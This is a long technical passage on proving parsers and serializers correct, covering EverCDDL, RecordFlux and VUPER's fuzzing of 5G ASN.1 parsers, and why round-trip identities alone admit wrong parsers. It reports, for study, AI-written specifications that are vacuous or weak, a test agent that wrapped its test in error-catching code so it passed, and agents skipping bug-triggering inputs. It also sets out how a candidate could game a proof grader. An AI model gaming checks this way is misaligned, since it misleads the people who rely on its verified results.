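The input is complete when the counter reaches 0. On the attacker's row of 81 bytes, the counter stays at 1 and the stack does not grow.

PulseParse, the library underneath EverCBOR, offers this method for any format in which an item's header determines how many items are nested inside it and nothing follows the last nested item. The combinator for these formats has side conditions like those of LowParse. The whole parser has the strong prefix property if the header parser does. It is non-malleable if the header parser is non-malleable and a message determines its header and its parts.

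F\* checks that the loop accepts exactly the strings that the recursive mathematical parser accepts. It doesn't check the stack bound, which its logic can't express. The team argues that the bound holds because the code uses loops and no recursive functions. When a program reads a validated array, EverCBOR gives it pointers into the input instead of building a tree. The serializer does call itself, but only as deeply as the application has nested its own data.

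### A CDDL description that passes

Most applications expect CBOR data of a particular shape, which they describe in CDDL. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* gives CDDL its first formal semantics and uses this description as an example:

`[ tstr, ("company" / "nonprofit"), { ? ("CEO": tstr), * (tstr => uint) } ]`

It describes an array with an organization's name, its status, and a map. The map may name the CEO, and it lists any number of employees with their salaries as non-negative integers.

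In the formal semantics, a CDDL type is a function that takes a CBOR item and returns true or false. The description of an array's contents is a function that removes items from the front of a list and returns the rest, or fails. Choices work as in a PEG, so once an alternative has succeeded, the function never goes back to try another. For example, `[ (tstr // (tstr, uint)), bstr ]` rejects an array of a text string, a number and a byte string, even though the second alternative would have matched the first two items. The first alternative accepts the text string alone, which leaves a number where the description requires a byte string.

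Maps are harder because their entries have no order. The description `uint => tstr` matches one entry with an unsigned integer key and a text value, so in {18: "foo", 42: "bar"} it could match either entry. The semantics therefore returns the set of all possible results, and a description is *deterministic* if it never allows more than one. With a star in front, the description takes every matching entry, so it is always deterministic.

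The team's tool, EverCDDL, accepts only map descriptions from a deterministic subset. It also requires that:

- no item matches both alternatives of a choice
- no item in an array matches both a repeated part and the part that comes next
- no two parts of a map description claim the same key

In the example, a text cannot be both "company" and "nonprofit", so the choice is safe. The map is harder to check because "CEO" is also a text string and could be the name of an employee. In CDDL, the colon after "CEO" means that if the key is present and its value isn't text, the whole map is invalid, so no entry with that key can be left over for the list of employees. EverCDDL therefore rewrites the list to exclude the key, which removes the overlap. The team proved that the rewritten description accepts the same CBOR items as the original.

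EverCDDL then derives a message type from the description. Here a message consists of a string, one of two constants, an optional string and a table from names to salaries. Some values of this type have no encoding, such as a message whose table lists an employee named "CEO", and the serializer returns an error on them. For all other messages, the team proved that serializing and then parsing returns the original message. They also proved that the parser never returns the same message for two different CBOR items.

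As in EverParse, the serialize-after-parse identity follows from these two results. The deterministic subset gives each item only one byte string, so the identity also holds for the bytes.

### A CDDL description that fails

The type `uint / any` allows either a non-negative integer or any CBOR item. Every non-negative integer is also a CBOR item, so the alternatives overlap, and EverCDDL rejects the description.

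Suppose a program has the number 42 under the second alternative. The serializer writes 18 2A, but the parser tries the first alternative, succeeds, and returns 42 under that one. Because 42 has the same encoding under both alternatives, the author has to change the description, for example to `uint / tstr`, or to plain `any` if the distinction doesn't matter.

Like the LL(1) test, EverCDDL's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. `{ uint => tstr }` describes a map with exactly one entry, so which entry it means is never in doubt. It still fails the published rules because the part inside the braces would be nondeterministic on a larger map.

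EverCDDL also rejects recursive descriptions because the generated code would need a stack that grows with the input. COSE, a standard for signing and encrypting CBOR data, uses recursion only to a depth of two or three, so an author can write out the levels by hand.

### Signing messages and checking a boot sequence

Once EverCDDL accepts a description, it generates data types, a validator, a parser and a serializer, and translates them into C or Rust. The generated C structure for one kind of COSE key has a field for each part that can vary but none for an entry that always has the value 1. Programmers can use the code without writing any proofs.

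The team used EverCDDL to build a verified program for COSE signatures. The proof guarantees that the program returns a message's contents only if the message has a valid signature on them under the given public key. F\* verifies the code for the COSE description in five minutes on one processor core, and the translation to C takes 23 seconds. Verifying EverCDDL itself takes half an hour on 24 cores.

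The team measured two versions of the program on a message with 896 bytes of content and an Ed25519 signature. One combines the generated C code with OpenSSL's cryptography, and the other is verified throughout and uses the verified cryptographic library HACL\*.

| Time in microseconds | With OpenSSL | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a COSE message | 39.0 | 53.3 |
| Ed25519 signing alone | 36.8 | 51.9 |
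| Check a COSE signature | 99.6 | 58.2 |
| Ed25519 checking alone | 96.7 | 57.3 |

Everything except the cryptography, including the parsing and serializing, takes less than 3 microseconds in each case.

The verified code was faster than the unverified libraries QCBOR and TinyCBOR at looking up keys in a map of 8,000 entries, taking 138 microseconds compared with 282 and 306, because the sorted keys let the search stop early. It was slower at writing a nested array of 100 million numbers, taking 2.06 seconds compared with 0.75 and 1.23.

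The program accepts only deterministic CBOR. COSE requires that encoding for the bytes that go into the signature but not for the message around them, so the program rejects some valid messages from other senders.

The second application was the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a protocol that records and certifies which software a device loads at startup. An earlier verified implementation worked only if the client shared memory with the service. The team added a layer that exchanges CBOR messages, with four kinds of input and two kinds of output. They proved that after a successful call to the signing function, the output contains a correctly serialized signature on the bytes specified in the request.

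### RecordFlux

*RecordFlux* (Reiher, Senier and colleagues, 2019) checks descriptions of binary messages by representing each message as a graph whose nodes are fields. Each connection between fields has a condition, a length and a position. A path from start to end is one variant of the message, and the parser accepts an input only if exactly one path is valid. In an Ethernet frame, one field holds either a length or a protocol code, and each has its own connection to the payload. The two ranges of values do not overlap, so no frame can take both connections.

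The current RecordFlux tool checks for ambiguity before it generates any code. AdaCore's *Overview*, a guide to RecordFlux, describes a small messaging protocol in which a length field follows the command PUBLISH, then adds a faulty version with two rules, one for PUBLISH and one for "PUBLISH or UNSUBSCRIBE". RecordFlux reports conflicting conditions and prints both. The check is stricter than necessary, because both rules lead to the same length field and a PUBLISH message would have the same meaning under either.

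RecordFlux lets an author define padding as whatever remains after the payload, so it can describe the TLS heartbeat message, which EverParse's TLS notation cannot. It generates code in SPARK, a language whose tools prove that the code has no runtime errors such as overflows. Reiher and colleagues replaced the parser in Fizz, Facebook's TLS 1.3 library, with this generated code. Maximum throughput fell by 2.7% for new connections and 1.1% for data on existing ones, mostly because of conversions between C++ and SPARK data.

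### Faults that no parser can repair

An overlap between alternatives is a fault in the description, so every parser that follows the description will have it too. For example, a check for disjoint alternatives would have flagged the TLS message without a type before anyone wrote a parser.

The same tools also find descriptions with impossible requirements. If an author gives an identifier the range 1 to 5,000 but only 12 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,095, RecordFlux reports that the field is too small. Any serializer would fail on the larger identifiers. EverCDDL rejects an array description that specifies any number of items of some type followed by one more of the same type. The repetition matches all the items of that type, leaving none for the final one, so no array could match.

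A description can pass every ambiguity check and still describe the wrong format. The EverCDDL team found two errors in the CDDL description that accompanies the COSE standard. The standard's English text, which is authoritative, forbids a message header from containing both key 5 and key 6, but the description allowed it. A header with both keys has only one meaning, so no test for ambiguity would detect the error.

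The other error involved an optional item in the array of bytes to sign. The definition relied on a reader going back and skipping the optional item if the rest did not fit, which CDDL does not do. In `[ ? bstr, bstr ]`, for instance, the optional part takes the only byte string of a one-item array, and the array fails to match because nothing remains for the second part.

AdaCore separates checking a description's internal properties from checking that it matches the protocol. For the latter, RecordFlux has a validator that runs a description on recorded messages and reports any valid ones it rejects and any invalid ones it accepts. This catches many errors, but because the validator compares only acceptance and rejection, it would not detect that an author had swapped two fields of the same size, such as the source and destination addresses of an Ethernet frame.

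## Can a wrong parser satisfy every round-trip property?

If a programmer swaps the same two fields in both the parser and the serializer, the mistakes cancel out and both round-trip identities hold. The same happens with any change of encoding made consistently in both functions. A parser can therefore satisfy every round-trip property and still misread or reject everything that other programs send.

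### Changing every string

Let p and s be a parser and a serializer that satisfy both identities. A *bijection* on byte strings is a function f that turns different strings into different strings and reaches every string. It has an inverse f⁻¹, which turns f(b) back into b. Now define a second pair, P and S:

- S(m) = f(s(m))
- P(b) = p(f⁻¹(b))

Both identities hold for the new pair:

- For every message m, P(S(m)) = p(f⁻¹(f(s(m)))) = p(s(m)) = m.
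- If P(b) = m, then p(f⁻¹(b)) = m. The serialize-after-parse identity for p and s gives s(m) = f⁻¹(b), so S(m) = f(f⁻¹(b)) = b.

If p is non-malleable, then P is too, even without a serializer. If P returns m on both x and y, then p returns m on both f⁻¹(x) and f⁻¹(y). Since p is non-malleable, these are the same string, so x = y.

Suppose f inverts every bit, so that each byte x becomes FF − x. The canonical version of the integer code encodes 300 as AC 02, and the new serializer writes 53 FD instead. The last byte of a correct encoding is always below 128, and inversion makes it 128 or more. The new parser therefore rejects every string that a correct serializer writes, yet it has all five of EverParse's properties.

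Such a fault shows up as soon as someone connects the program to a correct one. A smaller change is harder to notice. If f swaps the encodings of two large numbers and leaves all other strings unchanged, the parser is wrong only about those two numbers.

The identities allow any assignment of different strings to different messages. Take any injective serializer s, and let p return m on s(m) for each message m and ⊥ on every other string. Both identities then hold. If a format encodes each of its 256 messages as one byte, there are 256! such pairs, a number with 507 digits, and only one of them matches the format.

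The conditions for combining parsers don't exclude these wrong parser-serializer pairs either. Ramananandro and colleagues describe a combinator named synth, which applies a function to a parser's result. It can build a parser that reads a byte x and returns FF − x. This parser is non-malleable, because different bytes still give different results, and it has the strong prefix property, so it can be combined into larger formats as easily as a correct one. Reversing the order of all the bytes in a string also preserves both round-trip identities, but the parser loses the strong prefix property because it has to start at the end of the input.

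### Changing every message

The same argument works for a bijection g on messages. Let S(m) = s(g⁻¹(m)), and let P(b) = g(p(b)) whenever p succeeds. Then P(S(m)) = g(p(s(g⁻¹(m)))) = g(g⁻¹(m)) = m. If P(b) = m, then p(b) = g⁻¹(m), so S(m) = s(g⁻¹(m)) = b.

A UDP packet, for example, starts with the source port and then the destination port, two bytes each, which identify the sending and receiving programs. A packet from port 50000 to port 53 begins with C3 50 00 35. If g swaps the two ports, the faulty serializer writes 00 35 C3 50, and the faulty parser reads this correctly as a packet from 50000 to 53. But it reads a genuine packet from 50000 to 53 as one from 53 to 50000.

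A programmer who misremembers the order of the ports is likely to make the same mistake in both the parser and the serializer. As with the swapped Ethernet addresses, a test that compares only acceptance and rejection will not reveal the fault.

### A pair that never succeeds

Serializers can fail, for instance because a buffer is too small or a message too long. Many theorems therefore have the form "if s(m) succeeds and returns b, then p(b) = m." A serializer and parser that return ⊥ on every input satisfy such a theorem vacuously, because s never succeeds. They also satisfy the serialize-after-parse identity and non-malleability, which apply only to strings on which the parser succeeds. Of the properties so far, only those that require success, such as completeness, exclude this pair.

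The two round-trip theorems in Narcissus have this conditional form, but the Narcissus condition on serializers rules out the useless pair except when the format has no encoding for any message. Delaware and colleagues mention such a format as an extreme example of what a relation can describe.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. AI models needed about 20 minutes to prove a theorem about one of its functions, which builds a decoding table from symbol probabilities. The theorem gives the table's size and several facts about its entries, but it assumes that the function returns a table, so a function that always failed would satisfy it too. The developer also tested the function on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, which rules out a function that always fails.

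### What a format description adds

R(m, b) means that the string b encodes the message m under the format description. A serializer s *conforms* to the description if R(m, s(m)) holds whenever s succeeds on m, and is *total* if it succeeds on every message. A parser p conforms if p(b) = m exactly when R(m, b) holds, which is Narcissus's condition for a correct parser.

Suppose that the format is canonical, the serializer is total and conforms, and both identities hold. Then the parser conforms too. The proof has two directions:

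- Suppose p(b) = m. By the serialize-after-parse identity, s(m) = b. Since s conforms, R(m, b) holds.
- Suppose R(m, b) holds. Since s is total and conforms, R(m, s(m)) also holds. A canonical format has only one encoding of m, so b = s(m). By the parse-after-serialize identity, p(b) = p(s(m)) = m.

The parser therefore accepts exactly the valid strings and gives each its right meaning.

Given this theorem, a grader only has to compare the serializer with the description. The serializer is usually the simpler function because it never deals with malformed input. The inverted pair fails this comparison because FE is not the encoding of 1.

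According to *VUPER*, the serialize-after-parse identity keeps out malformed inputs, such as numbers outside their permitted range. The theorem shows that this is true only if the serializer never writes such numbers. The ASN.1 standard exists only as descriptive text, so a person has to check this by comparing the serializer with that text.

### When a message has several encodings

The second direction of the proof requires the format to be canonical. Otherwise, a parser may accept only the output of its own serializer. In the original integer code, the serializer s and the strict parser p′ satisfy both identities, and s is total and conforms, but p′ rejects the valid string 81 00. The first direction still holds, so p′ accepts only valid strings and gives them the right meaning.

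Specifications for such formats often drop the serialize-after-parse identity, which removes that guarantee. Suppose a parser returns 7 for 81 00 and the correct result for all other strings. The parse-after-serialize identity holds because s never writes 81 00, but the parser misreads this valid message when another program sends it.

For these formats, the theorem should be that the parser satisfies p(b) = m exactly when R(m, b) holds, as in Narcissus. If p conforms and p(s(m)) = m, then the serializer also conforms, meaning R(m, s(m)) holds, whether or not the format is canonical.

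A grader can also write one of the two functions and leave only the other to the candidate. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) uses run-length encoding as an example, which replaces "aaaa" with the pair (a, 4). The decoder is part of the trusted specification, and the encoder's output must decode to the original text, so an encoder that used its own format would fail. The round trip still allows the pairs (a, 3) and (a, 1) for "aaaa", so the specification also forbids neighboring pairs with the same character and requires positive counts. The three conditions together allow only one output for each text.

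### Grading five submissions

A small example format has two kinds of message. The byte 01 means "ping". The byte 02 starts a data message and is followed by a length byte and that many bytes of payload, so the message "hi" is 02 02 68 69. Nothing may follow a message. Because the length is a single byte, V contains ping and all data messages with payloads of up to 255 bytes. The format is canonical.

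Suppose a grader receives five pairs of functions:

- Pair A is correct.
- Pair B inverts all bytes in both functions, so ping becomes FE.
- Pair C has a correct serializer, but its parser ignores anything after the end of a message, so it reads 01 FF as ping.
- Pair D has a correct serializer, but its parser rejects payloads of more than 100 bytes.
- Pair E returns an error on payloads of more than 100 bytes in both functions.

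| Property | A: correct | B: inverted | C: trailing bytes | D: parser rejects long payloads | E: both refuse long payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(s(m)) = m for every m | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| if s(m) = b, then p(b) = m | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| if p(b) = m, then s(m) = b | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| the parser is non-malleable | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| the parser is complete | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
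| the serializer is total | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the serializer conforms | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the parser conforms | yes | no | no | no | no |

Pair B satisfies every property that does not mention R. Pair C contains the fault that made Bleichenbacher's forgery possible, and the parse-after-serialize identity does not detect it. Pair E passes if the grader checks only what happens when the functions succeed.

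The grader can reject all four faulty pairs by requiring the parse-after-serialize identity (p(s(m)) = m for every m), the serialize-after-parse identity, and a total serializer that conforms. All three requirements are needed, since B would pass without the serializer requirement, C without the serialize-after-parse identity, and D without the parse-after-serialize identity.

Pair E can also satisfy all three if its author may define V and limits payloads to 100 bytes in the message type itself. Both functions then handle every message in V, so every answer in the column becomes "yes". The proof is valid, but the program still cannot receive a payload longer than 100 bytes.

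### Weak specifications from AI systems

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined specifications that language models wrote along with their code. The studies found the same kinds of gaps, though they used general programming tasks, mostly short ones, rather than parsers.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a common coding benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must satisfy. The system's prompt put the expected results into test statements, which Dafny assumes without proving. Dafny had therefore checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right.

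Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. This is a rough measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge. The check looks only for the name of a definition, so it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts one that names a definition but is always true.

Every verified program in the researchers' own system passed this check, but 11.5% of those for one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% for another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification.

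*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13,716 generated Rust programs with specifications and proofs, covering 762 tasks. For the programs that Verus accepted, it also checked whether the specification was trivial, whether it agreed with known inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks without a flag. Tests on known cases were not enough, because Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the specifications that passed them. Some of the others may be correct, since a failed proof does not establish a difference.

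One of the faulty specifications, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9]. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

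When a system does ask for a specification, trivial specifications may be a smaller problem than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) sorts 115 failures of models that wrote Dafny programs. In 60 the specification was too weak, in 51 the verifier could not prove the program, and in only 4 the specification was trivial. A grader should therefore expect theorems that look reasonable but leave something out, as the round-trip identities do.

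Automatic checks for weak specifications might not flag the identities. *P³* (2026) covers Lean specifications for code from existing software projects. Its system uses mutation, which means it alters recorded outputs and treats a specification as too weak if the altered outputs still satisfy it. If only the serializer's output for ping changes, from 01 to FE, the parser rejects FE and the parse-after-serialize identity fails, so the specification looks strong. Pair B passes because it changes both functions at once. The system also uses a language model to look for specifications that are tautologies, have trivial proofs or don't depend on the functions, but the identities are none of these.

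*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a checker that rejects specifications containing only general conditions, such as memory safety or the range of a result. A round-trip identity relates outputs to inputs, so it would probably pass this check.

A more reliable method is to compare the specification with a list of requirements that the candidate cannot change. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) measures how many hand-curated requirements for each task follow from the generated specification, and separately scores whether the code satisfies that specification. A missing specification earns no credit, so a model cannot raise its score by proving less. For the small format, one requirement would be that ping is 01, which pair B violates.

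### What the grader has to fix

If the author of the code may choose any part of the theorem, a useless submission can pass:

| Left to the author | A submission that passes |
|---|---|
| Message type | V contains only ping, and the parser rejects every string except 01 |
| Relation | R(m, b) is defined as s(m) = b, so every serializer conforms |
| Theorem statement | "if s(m) = b, then p(b) = m", with two functions that always fail |
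| Size limits | the theorem covers only messages whose encoding is shorter than one byte, and there are none |
| Permitted axioms | an added axiom states the theorem itself |

Lean's developers warn about this problem in the documentation of *Comparator*, their tool for checking untrusted proofs. A parser grader has to leave p and s open as well as the proof, and Lean's developers call such open definitions "definition holes". In their example, the candidate has to supply a statement X and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The grader hopes for "true" or "false", but the candidate can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as X, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator checks the name and type of X but not whether it is a useful answer, so the documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person. Defining R(m, b) as s(m) = b is the same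 trick.

If the grader supplies V and R and requires that p(b) = m exactly when R(m, b), the candidate can no longer choose what the parser returns. R relates each string to at most one message, so any two parsers that meet this requirement are the same function.

But the candidate can still submit a parser that doesn't run. Lean allows a parser to be defined as "the message m for which R(m, b) holds, if there is one". If the format is unambiguous, the theorem follows almost immediately, but Lean cannot compile the definition into a program. Forbidding Classical.choice, the axiom this definition relies on, would also block many ordinary proofs, and Comparator's sample configuration permits it along with two other standard axioms. The grader therefore has to require executable code as well.

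An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof, so the grader has to list the ones a candidate may use. The list also catches unfinished proofs, because Lean treats its placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", as an axiom. Dafny and Verus programs can contain assumptions that the verifier accepts without proof, so a grader has to look for those as well.

Size limits should come from the format or from a stated need. The small format's limit of 255 bytes follows from its length byte, whereas pair E's author chose its limit of 100. A theorem can reasonably include a limit. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that the round-trip theorem for lean-zip covers inputs below one gigabyte. When a serializer may fail for lack of space, the theorem should also state how much space guarantees success. EverParse calculates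 such a bound for each message type.

Comparator's guarantee assumes that the grader has not compiled the candidate's file beforehand, because compiling it could let hostile code change the grader's copy of the theorem.

Reference specifications used for grading can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened their 762 reference specifications, selected 61 for review, and judged 36 of those to have possible defects. One lacked a guarantee it should have contained, and 11 generated programs had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 programs matched.

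## How well do the properties judge parsers that come without proofs?

Most parsers come without a theorem to check, but a grader can still run such a parser with its serializer and look for inputs that violate the round-trip identities. *Property-based testing* automates this search. The tester writes a *generator*, which draws random inputs, and a check that should succeed on all of them. A library then runs the check on the generated inputs. The Python library Hypothesis, for example, tries 100 inputs by default, and if the check fails on one, it looks for a smaller input that also fails.

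### What random inputs can reach

A test of the parse-after-serialize identity generates messages. Each message exercises both functions, so even a short run is informative. But the test cannot detect that the parser also accepts encodings the serializer never produces, as the lenient integer parser does.

A test of the serialize-after-parse identity must generate strings, but the identity restricts the parser only on strings it accepts. If the parser rejects all 100 generated strings, the test passes without comparing anything.

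The chance that random bytes trigger a malleability fault depends on what surrounds the fault. In the integer code, a random two-byte string is an over-long encoding if the first byte is 128 or more and the second is 00, which has probability 1/2 · 1/256 = 1/512. A run of 100 random two-byte strings therefore has a 1 − (511/512)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of including an over-long encoding, and a run of 2,000 has about a 98% chance.

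The same method would never have found Bleichenbacher's forgery. The padding, structure and hash take up at least 46 bytes of a 128-byte signature block. The 20 bytes of the hash may vary, but the other 26 are fixed, so a faulty parser accepts a random block with a probability of about 256⁻²⁶ = 2⁻²⁰⁸. A computer that tried a billion blocks per second would need about 2¹⁵³ years to get one through, although almost any block that got through would expose the fault.

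A tester who knows the format can serialize a message, then shorten the padding and append garbage. The first such string exposes the fault, but the tester has to already suspect this kind of fault.

### Property tests written by language models

Language models can write the generator and the check from a program's documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a prompt that lists valuable kinds of properties, including decode(encode(x)) = x and parse(format(x)) = x. For libraries with only one or two entry points, which the prompt describes as common among parsers, it suggests testing only that valid inputs don't cause a crash.

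The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest and judged 56% of the 50 valid. One confirmed fault violated a property close to a round trip. A function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly, so combining the chunks did not reproduce the original.

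Some invalid reports came from properties the programmers had never promised. For example, the agent tested whether a dictionary-like class in the requests library behaved like a dictionary, but its maintainer had already explained that it was not meant to. Tests can also pass even when the code has a bug. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had wrapped its whole test in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapper, and found a bug.

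Agents that are free to choose their own properties seldom choose round trips. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the compiler GCC. A round trip was the main check in only 3.5% of 500 sampled tests. Most of these programs read queries, settings or source code and rarely write them back, so the share might be higher for libraries that both parse and serialize.

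Many of the failures were false alarms. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 chosen at random and found that 9 were real faults. After a second agent filtered the failures and a person read the remaining candidates, the team filed 180 reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, and rejected 3. Only 24 of the 180 reported faults were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a tester notices only by knowing what the program should compute.

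One of these tests shows how to judge a parser that has no serializer. Cronie runs jobs at times listed in a text file. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of this time format from the manual and compared the model's list of times with cronie's. In the line `* * * * */2`, the last field means every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday. The model served as a reference parser but had no proof, so a person had to check whether cronie or the model was wrong.

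Models still have difficulty writing good generators. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen so that default random inputs almost never trigger them. With a prompt that explained property-based testing, eight models, the newest from February 2026, found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. In 31% of the failures sampled under this prompt, the agent had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, it had drawn values from the wrong range. A test of the serialize-after-parse identity risks the first mistake by default, because it skips every string that the parser rejects.

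Jing and colleagues left out core encoding and decoding functions because round-trip tests "trivially cover their bugs". That claim is reasonable for a bug planted in only one of the two functions, because the two then disagree about ordinary messages, but not for a mistake that both functions share or for a parser that accepts extra encodings.

### Comparing parsers with one another

*Differential testing* needs neither a serializer nor a format description. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) defines it as giving the same input to two or more implementations and treating any difference between their results as a potential bug. The method can catch bugs that cause no crash. According to *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025), protocol software has many such bugs, and conventional crash-seeking tools miss them.

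When two parsers disagree, the tester still has to find out which is wrong. *WFDB-x* (2026) reports on seven new versions of a C package for physiological signals, each in a different programming language. The developers ran all seven on random records and compared the results with those of the C programs. When only some of the seven differed from C, those versions were wrong. When all seven gave the same result but differed from C, the fault was in the C programs, which had read freed memory or let integers overflow.

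Comparing programs works only if at least one of them gets the input right. If they all accept the same invalid string, the comparison won't show the error. A reference parser derived from the format can reveal such shared faults, and *VUPER* tests how much it adds.

### Fields that an older phone doesn't know

VUPER consists of verified parsers and serializers for UPER, a set of rules for packing ASN.1 messages into as few bits as possible. For example, a number between 1 and 8 takes three bits. 4G and 5G phones and base stations use UPER for the messages that set up and control their connections.

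Phones and base stations often follow different releases of the standard. A message type can therefore contain an *extension marker*, after which later releases may add fields, and an older parser has to skip the fields it doesn't know. The VUPER paper takes an example from T-Mobile's network. A base station sends a message with two fields: nrofHARQ, which has the value n16, and maxMIMO-Layers, which has the value 2. Release 15.2.1 of the 5G standard defined the first field, but not yet the second. The message takes 33 bits:

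| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | the message contains extensions |
| 0010 | of the four original optional fields, only the third (nrofHARQ) is present |
| 101 | nrofHARQ has the sixth of its possible values, n16 |
| 0000001 | the sender's release defines two groups of extensions |
| 10 | only the first group is present |
| 00000001 | the group takes one byte |
| 10 | of the group's two fields, only the first (maxMIMO-Layers) is present |
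| 001 | maxMIMO-Layers is 2 |
| 000 | padding up to a whole byte |

A parser for the older release reads nrofHARQ, finds the length of the unknown group, and skips the group. The resulting message contains only nrofHARQ, and the serializer writes it as 0 0010 101. This differs from the string the parser read, so the serialize-after-parse identity fails.

The parser could reject every message with unknown extensions, but then many phones and base stations could not communicate. It could also store the unknown bits in the message, but the serializer for a release may write only the fields that the release defines.

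### A round trip with two levels

VUPER's parser returns a flag along with each message, to indicate whether the string came from the same version of the message type or a different one. The team then proves two properties:

- *Strong injection* is the serialize-after-parse identity, restricted to strings that the parser flags as the same version.
- *Weak injection* covers every string the parser accepts. It requires only that the serializer can write the resulting message, given enough space and an encoding of at most 128K bits.

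Weak injection prevents a parser from passing invalid values to the program. If a field allows only numbers from 1 to 6, the serializer fails on a 7, so the parser must never return one. Combined with the parse-after-serialize identity, weak injection also implies that parsing, serializing and parsing again gives the same message as parsing once.

The team tested parsers for Release 16 and Release 17 on 28,816 random Release 17 messages with extensions. Both parsers accepted 25,241 of them, and the older parser flagged each as a different version. Both rejected 1,952. Only the older parser accepted the remaining 1,623, which had malformed data inside an extension that it doesn't support and therefore skipped. Anyone who can alter a message can put arbitrary bits in a skipped extension without changing the older parser's output, so a program that relies on unique encodings must check the flag.

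Strong injection alone does not make VUPER's parser non-malleable, because the serializer and parser work at a given bit position in a buffer rather than on whole strings. They need the position because a field may start in the middle of a byte. Suppose a serializer writes "yes" as 1 in the first byte of the buffer and as 0 everywhere else, and the parser follows the same rule. Reserializing at the position where the parser read always restores the original bit, so strong injection holds even though "yes" has two encodings.

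VUPER therefore also proves *encode-invariance*, which requires the serializer to write the same bits for a message at every position and in every buffer. Suppose the parser reads the message m from bits x at one position and from bits y at another, with the same-version flag both times. By strong injection, the serializer writes m as x at the first position and as y at the second. By encode-invariance, x = y, so the parser is non-malleable.

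### Building a test from the proofs

The proofs and combinators take up about 12,000 lines of Rocq. An unverified compiler of 1,800 lines turns an ASN.1 definition into a parser and serializer for it. The team estimates four to five person-months of work for the Rocq code and the compiler.

The team then used the parser to test others by *fuzzing*, running a program on many automatically generated inputs. To overcome the problem of random bytes, they used a tool that takes a valid message apart, changes some of its contents and reassembles it, which preserves most of the structure. They combined this with random changes to bytes.

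Seven of the 11 parsers tested were open source: asn1c, pycrate, asn1tools, TITAN, rasn and two from the mobile network software srsRAN. The four commercial parsers were Objective Systems' ASN1C, ffasn1, and two versions of a parser the team calls ProASN, which they extracted from the modem software of a Samsung Galaxy S21 and a Google Pixel 6.

The team compared the parsed messages as well as whether each parser accepted or rejected the input. C parsers store messages in structures and Python parsers in dictionaries, so the team converted all results to JSON in a standard layout. They could not work out how the modem parsers store their data, so for those parsers they compared the number of bits consumed, which is a weaker test.

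More than 99% of the generated inputs revealed no difference. The table shows what remained for one type of 5G message from base station to phone:

| | asn1c | pycrate | ProASN | Objective Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 8 million | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 16 million |
| Saved differences | 736 | 1,203 | 112 | 1,682 |
| Only the tested parser accepted | 590 | 1,180 | 85 | 1,674 |
| Only VUPER accepted | 71 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
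| Both accepted, with different results | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| False positives | 75 (10.2%) | 12 (1.0%) | 4 (3.6%) | 8 (0.5%) |

In the false positives, VUPER rejected messages whose padding bits, like the 000 in the last row of the example, were not all zero. The standard does not explicitly require zeros there, so the team did not count accepting these messages as a fault in the other parsers.

### Twenty kinds of fault

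The team traced the differences to 20 kinds of non-compliance with the standard and sorted them by the property they violate:

| Property | Kinds | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weak injection | 2 | accepting a number or a list length outside its permitted range |
| Parse-after-serialize identity | 6 | rejecting or misreading a valid message |
| Strong injection | 12 | accepting a second encoding of a message |

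The parse-after-serialize group includes some of the most harmful faults. When a message type has an extension marker but no known extensions, the srsRAN parser ignores the bit that indicates whether extensions are present. If a newer sender includes extensions, srsRAN starts reading the next field too early and misinterprets the rest of the message. One fault in this group was deliberate. The parser asn1c rejects lists of more than 200 items because a short message could otherwise encode an enormous list of empty items, which take no bits.

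Four kinds of fault, all violations of strong injection, occurred in every parser tested:

- accepting a length in a longer form than necessary, such as 29 in two bytes instead of one
- accepting a message that announces extensions but contains none
- accepting an extension group in which every field is absent
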